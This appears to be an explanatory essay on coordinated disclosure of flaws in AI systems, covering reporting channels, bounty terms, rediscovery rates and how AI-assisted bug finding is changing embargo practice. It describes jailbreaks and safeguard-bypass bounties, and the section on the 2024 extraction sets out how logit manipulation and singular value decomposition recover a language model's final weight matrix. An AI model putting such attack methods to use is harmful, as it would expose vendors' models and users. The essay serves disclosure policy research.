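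Vulnerability catalogues reflect this uncertainty. A CVE entry requires a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. In 2019 CERT/CC published a note about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier. A method of copying Proofpoint's email filter did receive one.

CERT/CC's experience as a coordinator suggests that investigators have to look more widely for the cause of an AI vulnerability than they do for software. Its current disclosure guidance adds training algorithms, training data, model distribution and the way people use models to the traditional sources of vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, also sees a problem in how people report vulnerabilities. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she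 explains that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether other vendors share the same structural weakness. The report then often goes to a single company.

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the universal definition of a vulnerability with one tied to each product. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor would set out both in an extended model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. A researcher would submit sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor would first check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. It could also reject the report on statistical grounds. The researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data without releasing it.

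The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal, since the vendor is often the only party able to verify a flaw in its own model. The card is the weak point because its scope section lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year, and a vendor could exclude almost everything with a long list. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by counting any widespread use of a model as in scope, even if the vendor never intended it.

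Their process has been partly tried once, at Generative Red Team 2, a public hacking event in 2024. Participants received detailed model cards, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that the process is feasible. One of the designers was more cautious before the event, and called the process untested in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. An event whose organisers recruit the vendors and appoint the judges also doesn't answer the hardest question, which is why a vendor would accept a ruling against it.

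UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* focuses on reports of safeguard bypasses, which are ways around the protections a developer has added to a model. According to Professional Security, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started from the NCSC's existing vulnerability disclosure toolkit and drew up principles for both paid and unpaid programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies thought bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could help, much as disclosure helps secure ordinary software.

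Reports limited to safeguards are easier to judge because developers build safeguards for a stated purpose and can update them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also defined success in advance. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. That test has a yes-or-no answer, but it will miss a dangerous prompt that works on only three of the five questions.

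### The 2024 extraction of part of a language model

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could extract part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. After the researchers reported the attack, providers changed their interfaces to make it harder.

The attack exploited the last step in the model's calculation. In this step, the model multiplies its internal state, a list h of d numbers, by a large matrix of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary (z = Wh). Because h has only d numbers, the score lists can vary in only d independent ways, even though each list contains far more than d scores. An attacker who collects more than d of these lists can use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to count those ways and learn d. The same calculation reveals W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

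The interface reported probabilities only for the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could therefore raise an unlikely token's score until its probability was reported, correct for the increase, and repeat this across the vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues use the attack as a sample report for their own system. The sample gives d as 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and describes recovering the whole final matrix of each.

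A vendor might have called this expected behaviour, because each feature worked as documented. The report was easier to accept because the company stood to lose its own property and could compare the extracted numbers with the real ones, so nobody had to argue about sampling or intent. It also helped that the company could remove the most useful route by restricting how customers combine two features, without retraining the model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a similar, earlier response by Proofpoint, which reduced the information its interface returned after someone copied its email filter.

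OpenAI's terms have moved towards accepting this kind of case. In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI explained that model safety issues were not discrete bugs that it could fix directly. The safety bounty it opened in March 2026 still excludes most jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. An attack on hardware that nobody can patch would be unlikely to meet the second condition.

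### FLARE-AI and the single form

A researcher whose finding is in scope at several companies then has to describe it to each one. FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system intended to let researchers describe a finding only once. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. They identified five recurring problems.

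| Problem | Evidence from the survey | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find, and their rules unclear | Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports | A directory of 15 systems that explains when to use each |
| Scope and terminology differ | OpenAI has overlapping routes for the same category | Accepts every kind of flaw and classifies it at the start |
| Forms collect different facts | OpenAI's security form has 7 fields; one run by the research organisation MITRE has 53 | 6 required fields, and up to 30 in total |
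| Recipients seldom share reports | Little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Few systems warn reporters about images of child abuse | Blocks the report and gives guidance on the proper authorities |

The form's first two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it maliciously. The answers determine which later questions appear. A new Rowhammer attack that nobody has used would count as a vulnerability, while a model that gives dangerous advice by accident would be a hazard until someone is hurt. A third question screens for child abuse material. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients based on the answers, and sends the file to those the reporter selects. By default it keeps no copy,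 and the reporter can download the file instead of sending it.

One destination is VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers. VINCE is probably the most useful route for reporting an implementation attack. FLARE-AI's automatic suggestions rely heavily on which model the reporter names, but a flaw in a GPU affects whatever model is running on it. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work.

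A researcher with an unpatched flaw should avoid selecting every name on the list, convenient as that is, because each extra recipient could leak the report and some are public databases. Sending the report to a coordinator first, and letting the coordinator contact others, would keep the group smaller.

There is little evidence so far of how well the system works in practice. During the consultation, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the designers made changes. Some terms may still be ambiguous, because the sample report on model extraction classifies a demonstration by researchers as an incident that has already caused harm. The system was released publicly in July 2026, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster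 fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call it an early-stage project that depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA

The terms at these four companies suit different implementation attacks.

| Company | Relevant scope | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exposure of proprietary information; access beyond a user's permissions | Bounty | Possible through its security programme |
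| Anthropic | Internet-facing systems that it owns, operates or controls | Bounty | Possible through its security programme |
| Google | Theft of a model's architecture or weights, among other flaws | Bounty | Possible through its AI programme |
| NVIDIA | All its products, including GPUs, but not attacks that need physical access | None | Only with NVIDIA's written permission |

OpenAI takes reports through two programmes. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* covers vulnerabilities that expose its proprietary information, which seems to include a side channel that reveals weights. Its separate security bounty covers flaws that give users access to data or functions beyond their permissions. An attack that does both could go to either, and ITPro reports that both teams triage submissions to the safety programme.

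Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* clearly covers a leak in the traffic of Anthropic's own chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers a flaw in a cloud company's GPU running Anthropic's model. In the policy, Anthropic also asks researchers to send a separate report to every AI company that a flaw affects. FLARE-AI tries to remove this duplication.

Google is both a model developer and a cloud company, so it can receive a report in either role. It paid a bounty for GPUBreach, whereas NVIDIA, which made the vulnerable cards, offers no bounty. NVIDIA's public terms on the platform Intigriti cover its GPUs, but many of the exclusions concern website flaws, such as missing security headers. The terms also require researchers to demonstrate a flaw on the latest publicly available version of a product, which is awkward for hardware. GPUThor worked on one generation of cards and produced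 no bit flips on the newer ones that the team tried, so NVIDIA could reject it under a strict reading while thousands of customers still used the older cards. However, NVIDIA responded to GPUThor and acknowledged TEE.fail, which required physical access, so its staff may apply the rules less strictly than written.

Waiting times also vary. According to Intigriti's 90-day averages, NVIDIA takes just under three weeks to first respond and more than three weeks to reach a decision. In CISA's example, the first response takes two to three business days. Some reporters wait much longer. Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

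NVIDIA's publication rule could matter more than the delay, because it sets no date after which researchers may publish without permission. A flaw with no patch could in principle stay secret indefinitely. Researchers who want a firm date might do better to report through CERT/CC, which sets its own publication date.

### Safe harbours and the reasons for limits

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 per cent of traditional policies. The promise usually depends on following the programme's rules, so a researcher who looks for a kind of flaw the company excludes may lose legal protection as well as a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this problem for jailbreaks, where testing for harmful answers also breaches the developers' usage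 policies.

Implementation research can also conflict with ordinary terms of service. Bugcrowd warns that companies may prohibit reverse engineering and automated data collection, and wants exceptions from liability for researchers who stay within agreed limits. The Whisper Leak experiment needed more than 21,000 requests for its data set, which in practice requires automation. NVIDIA states that it does not consider testing unauthorised if it follows the company's rules, but those rules forbid large-scale automated testing.

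The call for broader protection grew out of a 2024 workshop on independent evaluation of AI. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe HackerOne's support for it. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell reporting programmes and would gain business if more AI companies opened them. This doesn't weaken the argument that researchers are less likely to report a flaw if finding it may have broken a contract.

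Companies have good reasons for some limits. A Rowhammer test on a shared card could corrupt another user's work, and a side-channel test could collect another user's prompts. NVIDIA therefore tells researchers to stop as soon as they reach someone else's data. Confidentiality also prevents people from using a dangerous method before the company has time to respond.

Non-disclosure agreements often go beyond that purpose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign one, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, although Anthropic's general policy encourages such warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a record of known dangers could help someone prove negligence.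 They offer no evidence that this explains any particular unanswered report.

They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but researchers could tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Anthropic already does much of this in a newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other vendors, and publish after coordinating the date. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

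Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If researchers test a model on rented cloud hardware, the model's developer can waive its own claims but not those of the cloud company or its other customers. Only further agreements or the law can protect researchers from those claims.

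## Deciding how much to publish, and when

A researcher who has reached the right company and has permission to publish must still decide what to put in the paper. Knowledge of an attack is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. Publication helps either group if they learn something from it that they can use. Most arguments about disclosure are about how much it helps each group.

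### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break this comparison into parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. For attackers, they ask whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a published method but not to discover it. An intelligence agency with its own hardware laboratory may learn little from a Rowhammer paper, and a petty criminal may not be able to follow it, but a competent programmer with a rented GPU could learn a great deal.

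Each part of a publication helps a different group of readers most. An original insight is most useful to experts who were already close to it, while people who could not have written working code themselves gain the most from having it.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be distributed. Ordinary software does well on all three counts, since a patch can often be written within weeks and then installs itself, but mechanical locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that the only simple, fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Owners of GPUs with vulnerable memory are in a similar position, although they can at least turn on error correction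 and stop sharing their cards.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication helps security less in AI than in computer security, but they were considering people who misuse AI rather than flaws in AI systems. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which that fraud exploits. By contrast, most chatbot providers fixed the leak of token lengths within a month. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion may still hold for attacks on AI hardware because, as with locks, somebody has to replace a physical object.

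### Secrecy and obscurity

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) compared the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships." The two seem to contradict each other, but he argued that each suits different conditions. In Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, publishing software code helps defenders because its flaws are hard to hide and programmers respond by improving it, while an army gains little by telling outsiders where it has laid its mines.

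According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), one of Swire's variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy protects a minefield because an attacker who steps on a mine rarely gets to try again. It protects a GPU much less, since anyone can buy the same model and experiment for months without alerting the maker. A cloud company's monitoring system is more like the minefield, because outsiders can test it only by using the service, where the company may notice them. The cloud company therefore has a better reason to hide how it detects attacks than the GPU maker has to hide how its memory works.

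Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He pointed out that people know whether somebody stole their chair today, but not whether somebody hacked their computer. If he is right, computer owners depend more on outsiders to tell them about weaknesses, because they may not notice when someone exploits one.

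Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, set out the general case against relying on secrecy, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. They concede that hiding a well-designed system can make an attacker's work harder, but argue that people who depend on secrecy tend to overestimate their safety and shut out critics who would find mistakes. They add that a flawed system is vulnerable whether or not anyone publishes an attack, and that published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. Even so, they favour coordinated disclosure over immediate publication.

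Kerckhoffs's advice was for designers, and it is less helpful once a flawed product is on sale. A designer should assume that attackers will learn how the memory works. But once thousands of cards with weak memory are in use, hiding a particular attack technique may delay some attackers. The finder has to judge how long the delay will last and what defenders lose in the meantime.

Withholding an attack can deprive defenders of more than a warning, because they sometimes need the attacker's methods. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) studied neural networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. Meyers used small voltage fluctuations on the chip to reconstruct images and sounds that users had given to the networks. He could also identify a model on a remote chip from its power use. Similar voltage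 measurements, taken while a network was running, revealed hardware faults and inputs unlike those it had been trained on. If researchers withheld the method for measuring these fluctuations, operators would lose a cheap way to notice that a chip was malfunctioning. A better compromise would be to publish the sensor design but withhold the trained system that reconstructs users' private images and sounds from its readings.

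### Rescorla's doubt

These arguments are based on the assumption that finding flaws is worthwhile, which Rescorla questioned in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and reports it. The vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into the machines of users who are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher stays silent instead, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and the cost is zero. But there is a probability p that an attacker finds it. That attacker uses it secretly for a while, at a cost C_priv, until it becomes public and the other attackers join in. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

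p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

The secret attacks would have to do more than four times as much damage as the public ones if p is 20 per cent, and one and a half times as much if p is 40 per cent.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from 1,391 flaws in widely used programs. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should have found fewer in a given program as it aged, but he saw little sign of this. His most generous estimate was that half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. He could not rule out a practically endless supply, in which case two people would rarely find the same flaw.

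Rescorla argued that even if someone eventually rediscovers every flaw, people would rather suffer the harm later than now. When he discounted future harm by 3 per cent a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if secret attacks added about 12 per cent to the total damage. He thought this unlikely because administrators soon notice when attackers use a flaw heavily. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort put into finding and disclosing flaws, though he admitted his data were poor.

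The argument applies unevenly to AI hardware. If a flaw can't be patched, attacks that follow publication can continue for as long as people use the chips, which strengthens the case for not publishing. But secret attacks can continue too, and some may go unnoticed, such as an operator stealing a TEE's key from their own machine. Rescorla also limited his conclusion to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. That exception covers the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU more clearly than the discovery that another serving framework decodes untrusted messages with pickle.

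Ariel Waissbein, one of several people who replied to Rescorla, argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and develops lasting solutions (quoted in a mailing-list message by Rescorla, 2004). Rescorla's formula omits this benefit because it counts only attacks that use one particular flaw.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, challenged the estimate of p. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and asked the people credited in them whether they had worked together. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had been found independently by two or three people while Microsoft was still preparing a patch. The true share was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

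Ozment's figure shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but it does not by itself reverse Rescorla's conclusion. With p at 7.7 per cent, secret attacks would still have to do 12 times as much damage as public ones to reverse it. However, the figure covers only rediscoveries made before Microsoft had a patch, which usually took less than three months, so the chance of rediscovery over a product's whole life must be considerably higher.

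Disclosure may also make vendors work faster, an effect that Rescorla left out for lack of good data. Ashish Arora and colleagues looked for this effect and, according to Ozment's summary, found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch, and to release it sooner, but also increased attacks. In a separate mathematical model, Arora's team found that setting a deadline was better than either publishing at once or never publishing. The best deadline was shorter than the vendor would have chosen, because a vendor saves money by working slowly while its customers bear the risk.

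A deadline cannot produce a patch for a flaw in a chip, but it can produce advice, such as the notice NVIDIA issued four days before the GPUThor team was due to publish. Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues, whose model Ozment also describes, suggest that the deadline should vary with how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and what kind of users it affects. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. This fits the experience of the Whisper Leak researchers, who never got an answer from some providers.

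### The chance of rediscovery during an embargo

An embargo on a flaw protects nobody from an attacker who finds it independently. If the chance of rediscovery is r in any one year and does not change, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T.

The GPUThor embargo lasted 118 days, or 0.32 of a year. People who discuss disclosure often use one of two estimates of r. The research organisation RAND found that outsiders had discovered 5.7 per cent of a private collection of flaws after one year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during the embargo is about 2 per cent. A Harvard team reported 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. At 20 per cent, the chance is about 7 per cent.

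The Harvard team later revised its estimate because it had miscounted flaws in Google's Chrome browser (Herr and Schneier, 2017, *What You See Is What You Get*). Many of the apparent rediscoveries came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The corrected study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), covers 2,679 flaws and gives an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android, so 20 per cent is still reasonable for Android but not for software in general.

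The formula also fits the data badly because the chance of rediscovery is not constant. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The table compares the formula with the two studies' measurements. CyberScoop reported RAND's 90-day figure.

| Flaws studied | Rediscovered within a year | Formula's result for three months | Measured at about three months |
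|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.87% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 6.0% | 20.2% |

For Android, the chance of rediscovery during a 118-day embargo was at least 20 per cent rather than 7 per cent. Rediscovery appears to slow after the first few months partly because people who find a flaw after it is public have little reason to report it, so the study could not count them.

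The two studies also measured different things. RAND took about 200 flaws that a private group had collected to exploit and counted how often the public discovered the same ones. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that this collection was small and might be unusual. The Harvard team counted cases in which any two parties reported the same flaw to a vendor, and many of those parties were searching the same popular programs for bounties. Neither study shows how many of the second finders were attackers. A second finder who also reports the flaw privately does no harm, so the risk to customers is lower than the rediscovery rate.

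### Why a fashionable target is different

For a popular subject of academic research, even the Android figure may be too low. Ozment lists several reasons why people find the same flaws: they use similar tools, they hear about a new kind of flaw and look for more examples, or they turn to a new kind of target at the same time. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. In a reply to Rescorla that Wash (2004) quoted on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon suggested that rediscovery depends on enough people being interested in looking in the same place.

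After GPUHammer, several research teams took an interest in GPU memory. The obvious next step was to corrupt the page tables, as researchers had done on ordinary computers years earlier, and all three teams that published in April 2026 did this. Academic groups also aim for the same few conference deadlines, which encourages them to finish at about the same time.

One coincidence isn't enough to estimate a rate of rediscovery, especially when people remember it because it was striking. But it does suggest that finders should base their estimate on the kind of attack they found. Someone who has extended a famous paper should expect others to find the same attack within months, but a figure closer to RAND's is reasonable for an attack that depends on rare equipment and an idea nobody has discussed. AI tools that search for flaws will probably raise the rates for software.

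Researchers sometimes excuse publishing an attack by saying that another group would soon have published it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this, because if every group reasons this way, nobody holds back. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a team that only suspects it has competitors. But if a team knows that another group will publish the same attack next week, its silence protects almost nobody, and the teams would do better to agree on a date and warn customers together.

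### Publishing part of a finding

A finder can publish some details of an attack and withhold others. In a 2004 reply to Swire, which Farber forwarded to a mailing list, David Byrden wrote that supporters of disclosure do not want to disclose every detail.

Researchers can better decide what to leave out if they know which part of the information is dangerous. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps somebody to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including hazards from specific data, such as the exact settings for an attack, from a general idea without any data, and from drawing attention to something already known. Leaving details out of a paper reduces only the first kind. Even without the details, attackers who learn that error correction on a GPU can fail know that trying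 to defeat it is worth their time.

| Form of release | What the finder withholds | Who goes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed code | Working attack programs, for a set time | Mainly people who could not write their own |
| Missing parameters | Exact timings, addresses or patterns | Readers without the equipment or patience to find them |
| Cryptographic hash | The whole finding, until the finder reveals it | Everyone |
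| Access on request | Code, data or a trained model | Anyone the finder does not approve |
| Private briefing | Some or all of the technical details | Everyone outside the meeting |

**Delayed code.** Rescorla cites research in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, then rose dramatically when ready-made tools appeared. Delaying the code, as the GPUThor team did, therefore withholds the part that helps the most attackers. The delay fails if skilled readers can quickly rebuild the program from the paper and share it, or if operators don't use the extra time. It also hinders defenders who want to test their own machines, unless the finder gives them the code privately.

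A paper can explain why an attack works but omit the numbers that make it work on a particular product. Omitting them fails when readers can find them by trial and error. If there are 1,000 possible settings and each takes an hour to test, 42 cards can try them all in a day. The omission works best when finding the numbers would require a long series of measurements on rare equipment, though few attackers would attempt such an attack even with the numbers. It also makes the result hard for other scientists to check.

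A researcher can prove that a paper exists without revealing it by publishing its **cryptographic hash**. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document. If the researcher publishes the paper a year later, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the paper existed when the original hash was published. This removes one bad reason to hurry, the fear that a rival will get the credit.

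The hash does not show that the attack works, and it gives defenders nothing to act on. If the hidden text is short and predictable, someone can guess it and check the guess against the hash, so the researcher should add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Announcing what the hash is about also creates an attention hazard, because a statement like "We have broken the memory encryption on this processor" may be enough to prompt several other teams to look for the attack.

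**Access on request.** In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect such articles. They published the code, but for several months they gave the largest version of the trained model only to researchers who asked by email. They then released it to everyone. With this method, the finder has to judge strangers, usually by their employer, and so may refuse a student or a small company but accept a dishonest employee of a famous university. Any recipient can also pass the files on.

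Access control fails in another way if outsiders can recreate what was withheld. Also in 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Their work showed that the restriction would not stop people with their skills and computing resources. It could still stop the many would-be attackers who could use a finished model but not train one, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's point about the Goldilocks zone.

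In a **private briefing**, the finder explains the attack to the people best placed to respond, such as large cloud companies or a government agency, and tells the public little or nothing. This is useful when a few operators control most of the vulnerable machines. It doesn't help operators who are left out, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, and anyone briefed may leak the details.

Some people at a briefing may want to use the attack themselves. Herr and colleagues describe the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US agencies decide whether to report a flaw to the product's maker or keep it for intelligence and police work. Flaws that an agency keeps can also leak, as when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the US National Security Agency. One of the flaws those tools exploited made the WannaCry worm possible. Before briefing an agency,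 a researcher should therefore set a publication date, and should tell the maker as well.

Besides withholding details from attackers, a finder can prepare defensive tools and advice and publish those first, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest. After GPUThor, for example, a small program that reported whether a server had error correction and the IOMMU turned on would have helped operators without revealing anything about how to hammer memory. Releasing a program that detects attacks needs more care. The Grover team found that when they filtered the model's articles with their detector, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a Rowhammer detector could likewise keep adjusting an attack until the detector no longer flagged it, so its developers may have reason to give it only to operators.

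## How AI-assisted bug finding changes the value of an embargo

The RAND and Harvard rediscovery rates date from 2017, when people did most of the bug finding. AI tools have since made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw during an embargo. They have also shortened the time attackers need to turn a patch or a paper into a working attack once the embargo ends.

Rediscovery is a reason to publish sooner, but if attackers can build attacks from patches faster, that is a reason to make sure everyone can install the fix on the day it appears. Suppose an operator takes 14 days to install a patch. If attackers need 10 days to build an attack from it, the operator is exposed for 4 days. If they need 1 day, the operator is exposed for 13 days, and a shorter embargo would not reduce that.

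### Reports, duplicates and time to attack

About two years ago, the Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week, according to LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*. Over the next year that rose to about ten a week, entirely because of worthless AI-written reports. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten reports a day, at least 11 times the original rate. Most of them are now correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers.

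Many reports describe the same flaws. In a kernel mailing-list thread, *Documentation* (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the team had received up to three reports of one issue within two days. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during an embargo. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that different groups often reported the same flaw in the few days it took to merge the fix (Greg KH, 2026). Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

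That is higher than the 21.9 per cent the Harvard team found for Android, but Bagnall's figure is a rough impression and covers no stated period. Like the earlier studies, the maintainers' accounts do not show how often attackers find the same flaws, but they are good evidence that people using similar tools on the same code find the same flaws, often within days.

Most of the evidence on time to attack comes from single cases. The Decoder described AI turning patches into working exploits in 30 minutes, but people tend to write about the fastest examples, so the typical time may be much longer.

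### The oss-security debate

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked other maintainers on the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes were still worthwhile. In that discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported this way, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

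Stanley gave practical reasons in his follow-up. He wrote that managing so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks before fixes were ready, and that overloaded developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services for help with fixes. If the reports were public, many more people could help.

Several maintainers agreed. Tarreau had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, and Tarreau (2026) wrote in the thread that they "now play against security", since users stay exposed while developers wait. Bachmeyer (2026) added that secrecy takes work and can delay the patch. If the second person to find the bug is honest, the maintainer gets a duplicate report, but if not, attacks begin while the maintainer is still keeping the bug secret. Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, noted that maintainers of the kernel and of several domain-name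 servers seemed to be reaching the same view.

Dahlman (2026) objected that the cost of finding flaws with AI varies greatly. A small model on a home computer may find one flaw, while another may take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Tarreau thought the model's strength mattered less than the user's determination, because somebody could run a small model several times. The duplicates support Tarreau's view for flaws that are cheap to find, but they are weak evidence about expensive ones, because two people would rarely find the same one even if such flaws exist. Dahlman also argued that dropping an embargo does not produce a fix any sooner and adds interruptions for people already overloaded.

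Stanley also worried that AI services might learn about a flaw from one user's prompts and reveal it to another. Colleagues told him that new data took about six months to reach a public model, twice as long as OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days. Some business contracts also forbid training on customers' prompts. This risk therefore seems smaller than that of ordinary rediscovery, at least while the training lag stays that long.

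ROI AI (2026), a company that uses AI to find flaws, defended secrecy more bluntly, writing that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because nobody had called any of its dozen reports to OpenStack a duplicate. A dozen reports is a small sample, and the company has a commercial interest in the practice. But it said that it would not have reported one serious flaw if it had known that OpenStack would make the flaw public. If other finders feel the same way, maintainers could receive fewer reports under a policy of immediate publication.

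Bagnall made the best case for still coordinating the release of fixes, even if keeping a flaw secret for months no longer makes sense. Language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

Tarreau removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, then releases the fix quickly. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that without those details, the people who package the software for users may miss security fixes. Greg KH answered that from the end of 2027, a European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require projects to report their security fixes. Until then, a fix released this way protects users who install every update but may not protect those who install only updates marked as urgent.

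AI can also reduce some of the work. Walton (2026) quoted Anthropic's advice to use models to check reports and remove duplicates. Bachmeyer objected that a model could throw out a genuine report, leaving the flaw unfixed. Removing duplicates is safer than rejecting reports, because one copy remains if the model has matched them correctly.

### What the Linux kernel's rules now say

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, went further than Stanley. In the thread where Tarreau gave his figures, Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau called this "only 99.9% true", because a skilled user may occasionally lead a model to something that nobody else would find, but he could not think of a way to word an exception. Zijlstra (2026) suggested that people could post code that crashes the kernel but should keep a complete exploit private.

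Torvalds announced the change in May, complaining that duplicate reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (announcement reproduced by GamingOnLinux, 2026). Private reporting made this worse because reporters could not see what others had submitted.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation now requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. But the reporter must not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and should only mention that one exists so that maintainers can ask for it. This is stricter than Zijlstra's suggestion, which would have let people post crash code.

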